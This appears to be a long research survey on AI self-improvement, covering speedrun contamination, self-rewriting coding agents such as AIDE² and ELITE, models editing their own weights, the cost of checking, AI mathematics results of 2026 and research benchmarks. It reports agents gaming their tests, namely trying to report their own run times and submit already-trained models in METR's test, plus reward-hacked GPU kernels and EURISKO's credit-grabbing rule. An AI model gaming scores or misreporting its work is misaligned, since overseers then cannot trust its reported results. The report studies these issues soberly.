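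Past solutions also leak into training data. METR first started some agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later records. METR discarded these runs as evidence and moved the start to record 78. It then asked the models about later records, and none could describe any. Cutting off the internet, as Prime Intellect did, doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The ideal starting point is newer than the model's training data but older than most contributions by agents. Such a point will be harder to find as agents contribute more.

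A developer may even have trained its model on the speedrun. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they have, so METR would prefer to test agents on several problems. Some of these would have to be private, or new enough that no developer could have trained a model on them.

Agents can also cheat. In early versions of METR's test, they tried to report their own times and to submit a model that was already trained. METR then moved the timer and the scoring into files the agents could not edit, and checked that each model started untrained. Jin and colleagues likewise replaced each program's loss function with their own.

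A subtler problem is that hundreds of trials against the same sample of text can favor changes that suit only that sample. A user raised this with Karpathy soon after he released autoresearch. The remedy is to test on a held-out task, which his leaderboard partly does. The agent was optimizing the loss, but the final model also averaged 0.269 on the 22 tests, up from 0.257 for the previous record, despite less training. That would be unlikely if the agent's changes suited only the sample.

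The only sure way to find out whether a gain survives at a larger scale is to repeat the test there. Autoresearch's gains survived a doubling of the number of layers, but that is a small step compared with the size of commercial models. In a somewhat harder test of the speedrun's methods, the speedrun's maintainer scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense and cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier program. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that most of the time saved in the speedrun came from doing less computation rather than from using the chips better, and savings of that kind don't depend on a particular machine.

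Other findings have reversed when the model and data changed. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned a small image classifier, then moved on to one almost four times as large with ten times as many categories. Blending pairs of training images had hurt the small model but helped the large one. The agent kept its old settings and didn't check them until a person told it to. A simple safeguard is to record the model size and data behind each finding and retest the most important findings whenever either changes.

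## Experiments in which AI systems rewrite themselves

The speedrun agents improved a training program but did not change themselves. When an agent edits its own code or weights, researchers can also ask whether each new version is better at making the next change.

Attempts to build such systems are older than language models. Around 1980, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program whose rules of thumb could revise one another. One rule earned a high rating by adding its name to other rules' discoveries, an early case of reward hacking. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, would rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. Practical AI systems can't produce such proofs, so later designs test their changes instead. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) had a language model rewrite the short program that directed the model's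 attempts to improve code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended this self-rewriting to a complete coding agent.

The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Its language model stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, chose a feature to add and wrote it into its own code. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

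Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. It did worse than the full system, which is some evidence that the evolved agents had become better at making improvements. But an agent that starts with few tools has easy gains to find, and a better editing tool helps it both fix bugs and rewrite itself. The design relies on skill at coding also being skill at self-improvement, which is less obvious for an agent that already has good tools.

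*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. Later systems called hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried to improve an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. It sees a public score for each attempt and keeps trying until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on its own tokens and on running its programs. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is its average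 private score over all the tasks.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades and rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces the original only if its grade is higher. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher grade has to come from using the money better. About a quarter of the rewrites that failed on the private grade had beaten the current best on the public scores, so they would have replaced it if the public scores had decided.

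Each accepted rewrite became the next agent to be improved, while the company's production agent, which engineers had developed over two years, ran the outer loop throughout. The main run therefore shows how far a fixed improver can take a research agent. It is not yet recursive self-improvement, because the rewritten agents never ran the outer loop themselves.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the human-built agent's 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. Some of the rise could be luck in the grading, so four benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide better evidence. The table gives the average scores on them, plus or minus one standard error.

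| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

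The evolved agents did better than the starting agent on all four and at least as well as the human-built one. Weather forecasting resembled none of the selection tasks, but both evolved agents found the same kind of improvement there in all three of their runs. The other two agents found something comparable in one run at most. Most of the gain had appeared by step 47, and the two rewrites accepted after that clearly helped only on the programming contests.

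The gains depend partly on the model inside the harness. The selection used Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly cheap model. With the much stronger Claude Fable 5, the final agent's score on the machine-learning contests was within one standard error of the starting agent's.

The evolved agents also did less reward hacking, although the grade did not measure it. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up GPU kernels in an isolated test, then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or kept less than half of its apparent speedup. The rate fell from 55 percent (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 39 percent at step 47 and 32 percent (12 of 38) at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39 percent. The definition also includes kernels that an agent wrote in good faith but that don't suit a real model.

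The starting agent always built on its best solution so far. The final agent searches more widely by switching among five strategies, and every five steps it develops its best solution under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full record. This made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which can leave money for more attempts.

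Some accepted changes were not useful. For example, one selection rule never affected which solution the agent chose. Another change fixed a scoring script that had crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed. Part of the rise in the grade may therefore come from better scoring rather than better research, though this would not explain the gains on the outside benchmarks.

### Putting an evolved agent in charge

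Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test". They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent in charge of three more. All six runs started by improving the research agent from step 47.

Runs led by the evolved agent had an average final grade of 0.780, and runs led by the human-built agent averaged 0.782. The evolved agent's runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent's runs. If real, that difference would be a large recursive gain, but the runs varied so much that the researchers do not claim either agent is better at making improvements.

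Noise enters at both levels. A lucky search can make a research agent's grade too high, and if the outer loop accepts a rewrite for that reason, every later step builds on the mistake. Averaging out this noise takes many complete runs. If the final grades of identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.005, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.004 between two improvers would take about 25 runs of each, and each run would last about four days at the pace of the main run. Srikanth and colleagues would also have needed to test the final agent from every run on the outside benchmarks, and they considered all this too expensive.

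More runs might not have been enough to show a difference between improvers. The main run ended at 0.778, almost the same grade as both sets of test runs, so there may have been little left to gain on the selection tasks at that budget. If so, the final grades would be similar even if the improvers differed, and the number of steps needed to reach a given grade would be a better measure.

A third set of runs, with the starting agent in charge, would also have helped explain the tie with the human-built agent. The accepted rewrites may have turned a poor improver into a good one, or the starting agent may already have been just as good.

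*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a simulated robot agent that improved across tasks by rewriting the text its language model reads. The agent also adopted one change to how it improves itself, but repeated runs did not establish that this change helped.

### Rewriting an agent without scoring it

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that also rewrites an agent's harness and leaves the model fixed, but does so without using task scores. In each generation, ELITE proposes seven improvements and builds each one into a separate copy of the agent. It then reads the resulting programs, works out which changes are compatible, and combines those into a single new version. Automatic checks confirm that the new version runs, but how well it solves problems is measured only after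 the whole process ends.

The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, starting all three from the same agent and model. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to select which agents to develop. The table gives the share of tasks solved with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of evolution |
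|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

The two systems that received scores improved greatly on the tasks used to calculate those scores, but hardly at all on the other benchmarks. Their agents had probably adapted to the 60 tasks rather than become better at programming in general. This weakens the case that a rising coding score shows growing skill at self-improvement, at least when the score comes from the same tasks that provided the feedback. ELITE's gains carried over better to the other benchmarks.

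ELITE's progress also slowed quickly. In one run of ten generations, the first accepted version raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60 to 81.7 percent. The next four accepted versions added a total of 5 points, with two setbacks along the way. Ren and colleagues did not compare how well early and late versions made improvements, so the slowdown could mean that the agent was running out of ideas or that the harness had little left to improve.

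### Models that edit their own weights

Changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could in principle improve the model itself and not just its harness. Developers normally change the weights with an automatic procedure that adjusts them all a little at a time to reduce errors. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked that procedure and had a model write its own weight changes.

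The model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. In each session, it could read its graded answers to mathematics problems, inspect its weights and internal activity, and run code that changed the weights. It could test an edited copy of itself against the original on practice problems, but all its tests and inspections together could use only 20 runs of the model. In the main experiment, the system then tested the finished edit on reserved problems, and the model chose whether to submit it.

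The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. Those edits raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 percent to 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 percent, and the last two gains are statistically clear. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. It helped mostly by reducing how often the model reasoned until it ran out of tokens. The share of unfinished answers fell by 7.5 points, while accuracy rose by 6.6 points.

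Every session in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the original weights, so the experiment repeated one round of self-improvement eight times, and no edited model ever edited itself. Since each submitted edit replaced the previous one, Fan and colleagues present accuracy as rising from session to session, but the best edit just happened to come last.

A second task tested whether the model could find a fault that was known to be fixable. The researchers overwrote a few rows of weights in a copy of the model, leaving the copy unable to solve any test problem. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It traced the fault to the right part of the network and restored the copy's accuracy to 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the original. Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit to itself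 that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which a similar model writes eight candidate edits, the system keeps the one that scores best on 500 hidden problems, and the edited model itself writes the next eight. Over five generations, the gains were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. The gain of 0.1 amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000. On a separate set of 500 problems not used to choose the edits, accuracy rose by 1.45 points in total.

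Zhang and Li conclude that the editor improves together with the model it edits, but their results don't show this. Each generation had the same limits on its sessions, and no later generation gained as much as the first. The later editors may have been worse, or they may have been better but had only harder edits left. Zhang and Li could have helped separate these explanations by having the original model edit the third-generation model with the same limits and the same records of earlier attempts.

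### Agents that rewrite training methods

An agent could also improve the method that trains its successors, which could benefit every later model. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in isolation by giving agents ten research projects, each with a working method for training or modifying a model. An agent had four hours on one graphics chip to rewrite the method and could measure its progress only with a quick substitute test. The researchers then ran the rewritten code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test the agent could not run.

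A score of 0.1 means the new method did as well as the original, and 1 means a perfect result. Six systems made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. The best system, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which closes about a sixth of the gap between the original method and a perfect result. The systems achieved a larger share of the possible improvement than these scores indicate, because a perfect result is often impossible. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. But in 124 of the attempts, the new method scored below 0.1, which means it did worse than the original.

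Most agents adjusted settings, budgets or the size of the model. Only 122 submissions changed how the model learns, for example by giving it a different objective, and they averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Allowing more reasoning raised the share of such submissions from 8 to 64 percent. Agents that reason more may also do everything else better, so the higher average doesn't prove that changing the method is the better strategy. The benchmark stops after one round, and nobody used the improved methods to train a better agent.

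### What each experiment tested

| System | What changes | Rounds | Did the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | 80 | Probably, from a very simple start |
| AIDE², main run | Harness | 99 | No, the same agent stayed in charge |
| AIDE², evolved agent in charge | Harness | 50, in each of three runs | No clear difference from the human-built agent |
| ELITE | Harness | 10 | Not tested |
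| Qwen3.5-27B editing itself | Weights | 1, repeated eight times | Not tested |
| SelfWrite | Weights | 5 | Not tested |
| AI4AI-Bench | Training method | 1 | Not tested |

The one positive result comes from a system whose first agent had only two tools. Researchers found no clear difference between an evolved agent and a strong improver. No experiment in the table used a better training method to produce a better agent, although large gains in ability seem most likely to come that way.

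### Checking takes most of the budget

AIDE² spent more on testing rewrites than on proposing them, and other systems have the same problem. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that self-improving agents use. The agents worked through a series of either 105 software-repository tasks or 89 terminal tasks, and most could change their harness or stored skills along the way. For three elaborate methods, the improvement process used more tokens than the tasks themselves. Checking old and new versions took between 75 and 94 percent of the tokens used for improvement. One method used 497 million tokens to retest old versions and 182 million to do the 89 terminal tasks.

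A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of the three elaborate methods in every setting and used about 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the agent revised one short set of notes on its recent failures, without testing the new notes. With only about 100 tasks in a series, the small differences in accuracy mean little, but the difference in token use is too large to be noise.

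An improvement that takes many tokens to make can still save tokens overall if the agent uses it for long enough. In one setting, an elaborate method called Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, then did the 89 jobs with 30 million fewer tokens than the note-taking agent. If it then stopped improving and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would make up for the 578 million after about 1,700 jobs.

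The cost of checking also limits how much a system can gain by improving itself. If checking takes 75 to 94 percent of the cost of an improvement, a successor that produced its proposals for free would save only 6 to 25 percent. To save more, it would have to use fewer or cheaper checks. In the main run of AIDE², 7 of the 99 proposals led to an accepted change. An improver whose proposals succeeded twice as often would need about half as many tests for the same number of accepted changes.

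ELITE shows that checks can be effective without using many resources, but it still needed some. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks for whether each new version runs properly, the average score over the three benchmarks ended at 52 percent, below the starting agent's 62.7 percent. Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has worked best where the checks are most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers highest and models that judge their own work lowest.

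## AI results in mathematics and science since 2025

Mathematics has the most reliable checks of any research field, and AI has made them much easier to use. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that turning an ordinary proof into a formal one, which a computer can verify, was extremely tedious until very recently. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled a long-standing question about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, and posted both an ordinary proof and a formal one in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Some results are easy to check even without Lean. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomials, that he had found with Claude Fable 5. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very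 unsettling change’*, others had verified it by the next morning.

Attempts are also cheap. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result in its October release took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Both estimates cover only successes, but the model solved just 372 of about 4,000 problems. If failures cost as much as successes, the total cost per solved problem was about 11 times as high.

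### Four famous problems in seven weeks

Between October 6 and November 23, 2026, AI systems settled four famous open problems, all with Lean proofs.

| Problem | Open since | Settled by | Date | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture (true) | 2002 | OpenAI | October 6 | One prompt to one agent for most results in the release |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (false) | 1999 | OpenAI, then Anthropic | October 26 | None in finding the core of Anthropic's algorithm |
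| Riemann hypothesis (true) | 1859 | Anthropic | November 20 | A mathematician guided the approach |
| VP ≠ VNP (true) | Late 1970s | Anthropic, then OpenAI | November 23 | AI wrote both proofs |

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible. One such method splits a network into two groups and guarantees that the number of links between them is at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. OpenAI released the proof of the conjecture with 721 other manuscripts. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them.

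The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. It held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n, as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

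2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but the saving is tiny. With binary logarithms and c set to 1, the exponent is still three quarters of n for a formula with 18 quintillion variables. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of its internal models found the core of a similar algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release.

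VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly. As Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial.

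People had the largest known role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean community certified the 17-million-line proof the next day.

Mathematicians disagree about how original such proofs are. *Scientific American* describes another AI proof, about covering a network twice with at most eight loops, as combining methods people had already tried and getting a bit more out of them. On this view, AI companies are finding easy problems that had been mistaken for hard ones. But according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the conjecture's proof uses a completely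 new construction.

AI systems now also produce the partial progress that Terence Tao found missing in early 2026. OpenAI classed 27 percent of its October results as solutions to special cases. The Riemann hypothesis is that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on a single line. One paper in the release proved a weaker result, that no zeros lie in the outer quarter of the strip around that line. Four other papers in the release cite this result.

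### Lists that empty and lists that refill

AI can run out of historical ciphers to solve. *‘Mixed feelings’* (AFP, 2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. These gains are limited because solving old ciphers doesn't create new ones to solve. Archives may hold forgotten ciphers, but a better model would only finish solving them sooner.

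In mathematics, answering one question can open others. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis reopened many questions that had seemed settled, because researchers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, it implied that the obvious way to find a group of k people in a network who all know each other is essentially the best. Fortnow points out that such conclusions may still be true, but they have lost their support.

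AI may not keep solving research problems even if the supply is endless. OpenAI announced one major result in May 2026, ten in August and 372 in October, but the increase may be partly because it tried more problems. Tao makes the general objection, in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, that "Successes are announced and failures are not." The October release did include the number of problems attempted, and its success rate of 9 percent was well below the 45 percent that OpenAI had reported earlier. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the lower rate doesn't show that easy problems are running out.

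The Erdős problems provide a better test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has cataloged 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, and 652 of them were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 that Bloom considered important and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and had to write the proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none.

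Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and further attempts.

| | First run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Problems solved | 2 | 5 |
| Average cost per solved problem | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

The three additional solutions therefore cost about $67,000 each. The successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384, so nearly all the money was spent on failed ones. This resembles the apple-picking model, in which a fixed agent soon runs out of problems it can solve. But Epoch AI also varied the agent's setup, so the figures don't isolate how the cost per solution changes for a fixed agent. Requiring proofs in Lean may also have prevented some attempts from succeeding. OpenAI's proof about the Erdős unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result missing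 from Lean's library.

A new model can solve problems that an old one could not. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that when players share quantum entanglement, their chance of winning many games at once shrinks as the number of games grows. Yuen recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that GPT-5.5 made little progress on the strong form of this theorem, in which the chance shrinks exponentially. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof that built on his 2016 work.

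The cost of solving moderately difficult problems is also falling. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems whose human proofs are unpublished, ran its third round in October. OpenAI's model solved seven of ten problems for $36, up from five of ten for $117 in the previous round. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, up from seven for $3,200. The problems change each round, so each system's two additional correct answers could be luck, but the cost per correct answer fell by more than half for both.

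AI has so far made continual gains in mathematics, but over less than a year and with a succession of stronger models. The Erdős results suggest that progress would slow considerably if the models stopped improving. To measure this properly, researchers would have to give each new model the same unsolved problems and the same budget, as Epoch AI plans to do.

### Calculations and laboratory work

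Theoretical physics shares some of the advantages of mathematics, because its calculations need no equipment. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave 50 unpublished research calculations to GPT-6 Astra. Each had a definite answer and would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers first marked several correct answers wrong because of errors in the human solutions. The score is so close to the maximum that the test can't measure much further progress. The test also didn't measure how well AI would choose which calculations to do, because people had already turned each question into a well-defined problem.

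OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to speed up experiments on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model designed mixtures of ingredients, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making a test protein was 40 percent below the previous best.

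Those 36,000 tests came in only six rounds, so GPT-5 had few chances to learn from its results. By contrast, an agent on the NanoGPT speedrun can revise its ideas after every training run. Faster reasoning would not have sped up the laboratory's chemistry, and the price of basic ingredients limits how cheap a recipe can get. It is unknown whether the same method can keep finding savings for other proteins.

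AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed. The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz as saying that AI's suggestions allow "five experiments rather than 50". This is one scientist's impression, and each remaining experiment takes as long as before. But it is consistent with Cunningham's argument that choosing tests well saves the most when tests are expensive.

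### Review, understanding and importance

Thirty experts spent two days grading First Proof's third round, in which five systems attempted ten problems each. Grading took more than one expert day per solution, whereas each of GPT-6 Astra's attempts cost less than $4. The experts found that only four of the model's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

Other parts of the research system face the same imbalance. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv's explanation of the rule, calls the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and rose to 42,152 in October despite the limit, according to Times Higher Education.

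STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 for each of its previous two editions. Its program committee had already limited authors to five papers each and made submissions public under the authors' names. It also requires a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. The committee adopted these rules because, according to *STOC 2027* (2026), AI makes it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Computational Complexity's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a similar proposal for universities to consider at most three of a job candidate's works from July 2026 onward and test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them.

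Lean saves reviewers only part of this work. By October 10, 42 percent of OpenAI's new results had a complete Lean proof, but according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for research mathematics. Lean coverage is growing quickly, though. Fortnow drafted *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) to explain why results like OpenAI's theorem on randomness and computer memory are so hard to put into Lean, but OpenAI posted a Lean proof of that theorem before he published the piece.

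A correct proof may still teach people little. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes struggling with an AI proof that solved one of the researcher's own open problems. The proof looked well written but gave little intuition, and it included complicated steps at points where most people would have looked for a simpler approach.

Famous results soon get simpler proofs. Two researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another that appeared a month later. The Riemann proof shrank from 17 million lines of Lean to 76,000 in five days. Few of the other 372 results are likely to get that much attention. Readers who get stuck on a proof can now ask an AI for help, though, as Fortnow notes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), where he says he gave up on fully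 understanding some important human proofs.

Judging a problem's importance is harder to automate than checking a proof because it has no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the organization relied on mathematicians' opinions to rank open problems by significance, and Bloom also used personal judgment to choose 68 Erdős problems. If AI systems also start posing most of the new problems, the number solved will be a less reliable measure of how much mathematics has advanced.

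### Which gains return to AI research

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves both mathematical constructions and the software that AI companies rely on. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the system keeps good programs as starting points for further changes (Novikov et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The Darwin Gödel Machine applied much the same procedure to its own code. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) made the search more efficient, beating the best known solution to a circle-packing problem with only about 150 trial programs.

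AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous method, from 1969, needed 49. Each further saving brings the count closer to a fixed but unknown minimum.

AlphaEvolve's savings in computing are also small in percentage terms, but they reduce the cost of later AI work. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made one important kernel 23 percent faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1 percent gain equals about three days of progress at that rate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also lists improvements to the circuits of production chips among the system's results. As with GPU kernels in general, the gains on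 any one program or chip are limited, but new programs and chips can allow further gains.

The proofs of late 2026 have much weaker direct effects on AI research. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat the method that practical programs already use. OpenAI's October release seems more relevant because it included a faster way to multiply large matrices, which takes up most of the computing in AI training. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the new method takes about n^2.25 steps for n × n matrices, compared with n^3 for the method taught in schools. But earlier record methods are faster only for matrices far larger than any that AI models use, so the new one may not make training cheaper.

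Mathematics could still help AI research indirectly, by giving models an unlimited supply of practice tasks that a computer can grade. Any benefit would depend on how much skill at proving theorems carries over to designing experiments and training methods.

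## Benchmarks, trials and surveys of AI help in research

Some benchmarks directly measure skill at experiments and training methods. The best-known early one is RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. Its seven machine-learning research tasks include speeding up a GPU kernel and using small experiments to choose settings for a larger model. The starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

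With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, counting the best of several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they improved much less with additional time.

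Those agents ran on models from 2024, and newer models have since reached the ceiling of other tests from that period. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a benchmark for reproducing research results, on which AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the ceiling 15 months later.

Benchmark developers have responded with harder tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including recursive self-improvement. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but consider it bad at software engineering. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence of skill at AI research, which involves a lot of software engineering.

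### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI introduced its own index with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7 percent. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to recursive self-improvement, the index covers finding faults in research systems, optimizing GPU kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments, and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The 57.9 percent is therefore not a pass rate, nor does it mean that the model is 57.9 percent of the way to recursive self-improvement.

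The index also doesn't measure recursive gain. The 16-point rise shows that the newer model is better at a particular set of research tasks. It doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI's staff, data and chips also contributed. It also doesn't show how many fewer resources GPT-5.6 Sol would need for a comparable further improvement. OpenAI could test the second point by giving both models the same budget to improve the same training method, then comparing the models that the two new methods produce. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so both scores describe older models.

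### Tasks that researchers give to agents

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, which real research tasks often lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well agents do the work that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026, agents working without help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

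Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

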